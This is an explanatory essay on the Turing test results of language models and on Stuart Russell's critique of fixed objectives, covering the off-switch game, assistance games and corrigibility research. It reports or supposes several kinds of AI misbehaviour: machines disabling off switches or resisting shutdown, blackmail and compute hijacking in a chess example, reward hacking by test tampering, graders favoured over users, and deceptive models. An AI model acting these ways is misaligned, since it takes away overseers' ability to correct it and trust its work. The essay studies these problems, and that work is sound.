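| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Interrogators chose ELIZA much less often than the half of the time expected from guessing, so they could tell people from a weak program. They could not tell people from the best models with a persona, and they picked GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times out of four.

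Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, or more precisely, how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. The scores don't rank systems by intelligence, since GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA and did no better. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when they noticed that a witness didn't know something any AI should know. A capable model therefore has to hide some of its abilities to pass, like the chess program that needed to add blunders.

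Because the persona is important, it is unclear whether the model or the person who wrote the persona deserves the credit. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish and had it write its own role instructions. They expected it to fail, because training data contain less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language. But judges identified the human correctly in 17 of 36 games, got it wrong in 16 and were undecided in three. The judges did worst when they relied on language, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human.

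This is some evidence that newer models need less help, but 36 games are too few to establish that people and machine were indistinguishable. The results are statistically compatible with judges being correct about two-thirds of the time.

Other researchers have changed the Turing test. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats of four, then had everyone, including the models, say who was human. People still sometimes mistook models for humans. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested whether a machine could pass for a particular person. They gave a language model access to ten years of one author's messages, and the author's friends and colleagues served as judges. When the model competed against a friend who was also impersonating the author, judges chose the model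 in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against the real author, they chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds, but neither result differs reliably from chance.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes those who think that language models have passed the Turing test and are therefore intelligent, those who think they have passed without being intelligent, and those who deny that they have passed.

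Russell and Norvig's remark that researchers put little effort into passing the Turing test holds up fairly well. OpenAI and Meta built GPT-4.5 and Llama as general-purpose models, and two cognitive scientists got them to pass with about a page of instructions. GPT-4o's low score also supports the view that passing is a poor research goal, since a very useful model can fail.

Russell and Norvig's comparison with flight, which they use to argue against copying people, is less convincing now. Language models learned to converse, and acquired much of their general knowledge, by imitating human writing. Fooling an interrogator is still a poor test of a machine's abilities, but imitation turned out to be a good way to build a capable machine.

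## Why did Russell come to call the standard model a mistake?

A rational agent needs a performance measure, and in practice a person has to supply it. In the fourth edition of AIMA, Russell and Norvig use "the standard model" to mean the usual arrangement, in which people specify the objective in full and the machine works out how to achieve it. Control theory, operations research, statistics and economics work in much the same way. In a section called "Beneficial machines", they write that this is "probably not the right model in the long run". Writing alone in *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) is more definite, concluding that the standard model, "despite all its achievements, is a mistake."

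Russell says the mistake was taking a definition of intelligence that suits people and applying it to machines. People act intelligently when their actions achieve their own objectives. A machine, however, gets its objectives from people, who can seldom state completely and correctly what they want. If they leave out something important, a more capable machine will do more damage. Russell therefore argues that it isn't rational for people to deploy a machine with a fixed objective when there is a significant chance that the objective differs from theirs.

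AIMA corrects the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt by giving it a better performance measure. Russell later stopped expecting designers to find a complete measure. Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty* traces this change to a winter evening in 2014, when Russell was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the Paris Metro on his way to a choir rehearsal. It struck him that AI should support moments like that one, which nobody could put into words.

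### How a fixed objective goes wrong

AIMA gives the example of a self-driving car told to "reach the destination safely." This objective is incomplete because every road carries some risk from other drivers and failing equipment, so a car that put safety strictly first would stay in the garage. The designer has to decide how much risk a journey is worth, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how hard it may brake with a passenger inside, all of which are difficult to settle in advance. Russell and Norvig define the value alignment problem as the problem of making a machine's objective agree with people's true preferences.

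Even chess has this problem, although its rules define winning. Russell and Norvig point out that a machine able to act beyond the board could improve its chances by blackmailing its opponent or hijacking extra computing power. Neither would be a malfunction if winning were its only objective.

Russell often uses the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then lost his food, his drink and his family. Midas stated his wish clearly, but it was still wrong because it left out everything he wanted to keep unchanged. In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, Walsh (2026) applies the story to poorly thought-out prompts given to advanced AI.

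People could limit the damage by switching the machine off, but a fixed objective gives the machine a reason to stop them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, explains that the machine needs no survival instinct to do this. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so staying switched on helps with almost any task.

### What Russell keeps

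Russell rejects the fixed, known objective but keeps the principle of choosing actions by their expected value. His proposed machine averages over both what people might want and what might happen. It still fits the older definition of a rational agent, which doesn't require the machine to know the performance measure. Russell objects to giving a machine somebody's guess at the measure and having it treat the guess as certain. For chess on an ordinary board the guess is correct, and he accepts the standard model there as an extreme special case of his own.

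His book *Human Compatible* (2019) sets out three principles for the replacement:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its information about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

Behaviour here includes commands, requests, choices and doing nothing. The mathematical version is the assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In its simplest form, a human and a machine share one reward function, but only the human knows it. The machine starts with a probability for each reward function the human might have, and updates these probabilities as the human acts. The human may also choose actions to teach the machine, which makes this different from watching an expert working alone.

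### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this idea to shutdown. Their machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the machine off. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) recounts Russell's example of an assistant named Rob who considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60.

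| Rob's choice | Calculation | Expected value to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | midpoint of −40 and 60 | 10 |
| Switch off | nothing happens | 0 |
| Ask Alice | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 | 18 |

Alice has a 60% chance of liking the hotel, and its average value to her if she does is 30. If she wouldn't like it, she refuses and loses nothing. Asking is worth 8 more than booking at once because it avoids a 40% chance of an average loss of 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring is the machine's best option if the human always judges correctly and, given the machine's information, the action could turn out either good or bad. Rob gains nothing by disabling the off switch, since Alice would use it only to prevent a mistake.

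The example also shows when uncertainty about the objective matters. If Rob could learn nothing more about Alice's wishes, it should act exactly as if the hotel were certainly worth 10. Russell accepts that one can replace the range of possible values with its average in such cases. But Rob needs the full range when more evidence can arrive, because a machine that is certain of the value has no reason to ask.

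Rob's incentive to ask depends on Alice's judgement. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability p, whether the hotel is good or bad. Asking is then worth:

18(1 − p) − 8p = 18 − 26p

This is more than 10 only when p is below about 0.31, so if Alice is wrong a third of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. In their own model of human error, people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and the machine again weighs its uncertainty against the human's unreliability.

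Rob also has less reason to ask when he is more confident that the hotel is worth booking. In another of Neth's examples, he thinks it is worth between −10 and 90, so booking at once is worth 40 and asking a perfect judge is worth 40.5. With the same error model as before, asking is worth 40.5 − 41p, so it beats booking only if Alice is wrong less than about 1.2% of the time. If Rob's range narrows to between 5 and 15, asking gains nothing even when Alice is always right, and any chance of error makes it worse than booking.

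A designer can't fix this by making Rob as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful to the person it serves.

### Does anyone defend the standard model?

Few AI researchers would claim that people can write down everything they want, but Russell argues that researchers design their algorithms as if people could. A search algorithm takes a goal and a cost function as inputs, and a reinforcement learning algorithm takes a reward function. Neither normally includes a step for checking whether the input is wrong.

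Russell observes that in the 1980s AI researchers accepted uncertainty about the state of the world and the effects of actions, but kept assuming that the objective was known. They did so even for problems such as recommending medical treatments, where patients, families, doctors and insurers may want different things. He wants researchers to rebuild each area of AI without this assumption. This is a good proposal because researchers can reject an assumption in conversation and still rely on it in their code.

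### Will the machine really defer?

The off-switch theorem assumes that the machine models the human's possible rewards correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a single programming error violates this assumption. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A safe action is worth 1. In one game out of ten, the machine's reward function has a plus sign in place of a minus, so the machine computes 54 instead of −50.

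The faulty machine ranks the risky action highest whichever preference the human has, so an instruction to shut down gives it no reason to stop. The disaster happens in 5% of games and lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, the game has a negative expected value however the human plays. Hard-coding the machine to obey a shutdown command raises the expected value to 0.9, but the value becomes negative again if the machine can find a way around the button.

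A fixed-objective machine with the same error would do no better, so Carey's example doesn't support returning to the standard model, but it does show that people shouldn't rely on uncertainty alone. An off switch is meant for cases where other safeguards have failed, and Carey argues that it should depend on one small, verified piece of code rather than on an entire reward model being right. A designer could add such a switch to a machine that plays assistance games.

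The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related difficulty, the "problem of fully updated deference". A machine in the off-switch game defers to the human because it can still learn something from them. Once it has learned all it expects to learn, it no longer has that reason to defer, as when Rob's range narrows to between 5 and 15.

The human may not be the best source of information either. If Alice is wrong 10% of the time, asking her is worth 15.4. If Rob could learn the hotel's exact value to her from her old messages, reading them and ignoring her answer would be worth 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper that a machine with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it can, and then decide.

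Rob is dangerous if it is confident but wrong about Alice's preferences, perhaps because her true preferences were never among the possibilities it started with. If Rob has learned them correctly, Alice loses nothing. Russell claims that a machine solving an assistance game won't make people worse off on average, provided that its starting probabilities meet certain conditions. It is hard to see how a designer could verify those conditions for real human preferences. The off-switch game therefore explains why a machine would accept correction while it is learning, but not why it would continue to do so afterwards.

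Neth adds that the incentive to learn can fail if a machine is especially averse to risk, or if it isn't certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and exact updating is computationally intractable. Neth also notes that a microphone that turns "no" into "yes" has the same effect as a human who errs, and a confident Rob has very little tolerance for either error.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) challenges the part of the standard model that Russell keeps, which is maximizing a single reward in expectation. It proves that no such reward can meet all five of a standard set of criteria for accepting correction, across a class of environments where the machine can shut down or rewrite its own reward. It proposes using several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety first. It is less clear that the proof defeats assistance games, because rewriting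 a reward signal doesn't change what the human wants.

### Are preferences the right target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the first of Russell's principles. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values can't be compared on a single scale. They also point out that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. In their view, an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and the people affected should negotiate those standards.

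Russell's broad use of "preferences" answers some of this. He means preferences over complete futures, which can include a wish for fairness or for other people's happiness. This does not help when someone can't rank two careers, because the machine then has no complete ranking to learn. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but allows such gaps in people's preferences.

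Russell himself raises the problem that people's preferences change. He asks whether a machine should serve a person as they were in 2022 or as they will be in 2035. It might also be easier for the machine to change people's preferences than to satisfy them, and Neth notes Russell's worry that social media algorithms already have an incentive to do this.

People's preferences also conflict, so a machine that affects many people needs a way to compare their gains and losses, and to decide whether a sadist's pleasure counts. Russell lists these as open problems, but they limit his criticism more than he acknowledges, because a rule for combining people's preferences is itself an objective that somebody has to supply. People may get that rule wrong too, and a machine can't learn which rule is fair by watching their behaviour.

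### Can machines solve assistance games?

Finding the best strategy in an assistance game requires planning over everything the machine might come to believe, and for years researchers managed it only in small examples. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell, tested a larger game in *AssistanceZero*. A person and an assistant build a structure together in a game based on Minecraft. Only the person knows what the structure should look like, and there are more than 10^400 possible goals.

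AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by combining a neural network with search. Its network also predicts the human's actions and the reward, so the assistant can plan while unsure of the goal. AssistanceZero outperformed assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning. In a human study, it significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed to finish a building.

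This is good evidence that assistance games can scale beyond toy problems. But a Minecraft building is an unusually well-defined goal, since a list of blocks describes it completely. The study also measured only how helpful the assistant was. It didn't test whether the assistant would accept shutdown or cope with a mistaken model of its user.

Two papers from July 2026 add theory. One of them, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-authored, gives the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. Over time, the reward earned by the human and the assistant approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held assumption in complexity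 theory is false. The human's preferences may change from round to round, but their sequence must be fixed before play begins, so the guarantee doesn't cover the case Russell worries about, where the machine's actions change what people want.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show that learning from behaviour can fail even in a very simple task. A robot and a human build one of two shapes from blocks. The next block must go at the side for the first shape, but can go at the side or on top for the second. Suppose the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the second shape and assumes that the human acts as if working alone. A human who wants the first shape then can't stop the robot from building the wrong one, because placing a block at the side is too weak a signal to make the robot favour the first shape.

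The robot can solve this by treating the human's moves as messages. A person who wanted the second shape could have shown this by placing the block on top, so a block at the side suggests the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, this kind of reasoning identifies the goal in one step and takes little computation.

### Does the criticism reach language models?

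A language model's training combines imitation of human text with reinforcement learning on many different tasks, so nobody gives it one explicit objective. Neth grants that AI agents follow decision rules such as maximizing expected utility, but notes that nothing in the design of today's models obviously corresponds to such a rule. If so, neither the standard model nor the off-switch theorem describes today's models exactly.

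The reinforcement learning stage comes closest to what Russell criticizes, since someone chose how to score each task. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* (2026) describes how RLVR, a form of reinforcement learning that uses automatic checks, can reward cheating, hacking and hiding. A model that passes a software test by tampering with it still earns the score.

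*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested whether models care about scores, which high scores in training don't establish. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. This suggests that training on a score can produce a system that pursues the score over what people want, even though nobody gave it that objective. The evidence comes from a single run, so it doesn't establish how strong the effect is in released models.

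Imitation carries a different risk. In November 2026, Russell warned that systems trained on human data could also learn self-preservation and take pre-emptive action against people, according to Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct* (2026). The robot in the coffee example resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, but a language model might resist because people do, whatever its goal. Uncertainty about the objective would not remove a habit learned by imitation, so this risk needs a separate remedy.

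Researchers can also apply assistance games directly to language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents a method for a conversational assistant to decide whether to act on a request or ask what the user meant. As in the hotel example, the assistant asks when the answer is likely to be worth having. The experiments use a language model to simulate the user, so they don't establish how well the method works with people.

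Russell now has doubts about the word "alignment". In October 2026, he spoke to The Information after OpenAI scrapped a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had proved deceptive and otherwise misaligned in tests. "I think it's about time," he said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. He first used the term in 2014 and regrets it, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). He thinks the term leads people to believe that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable.

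This is consistent with Russell's position in *Human Compatible*, though the headline makes it sound like a retreat. In the book, the machine is useful and open to correction while it is still unsure what people want. Russell also called for governments to certify AI models before release, as they do passenger aircraft.
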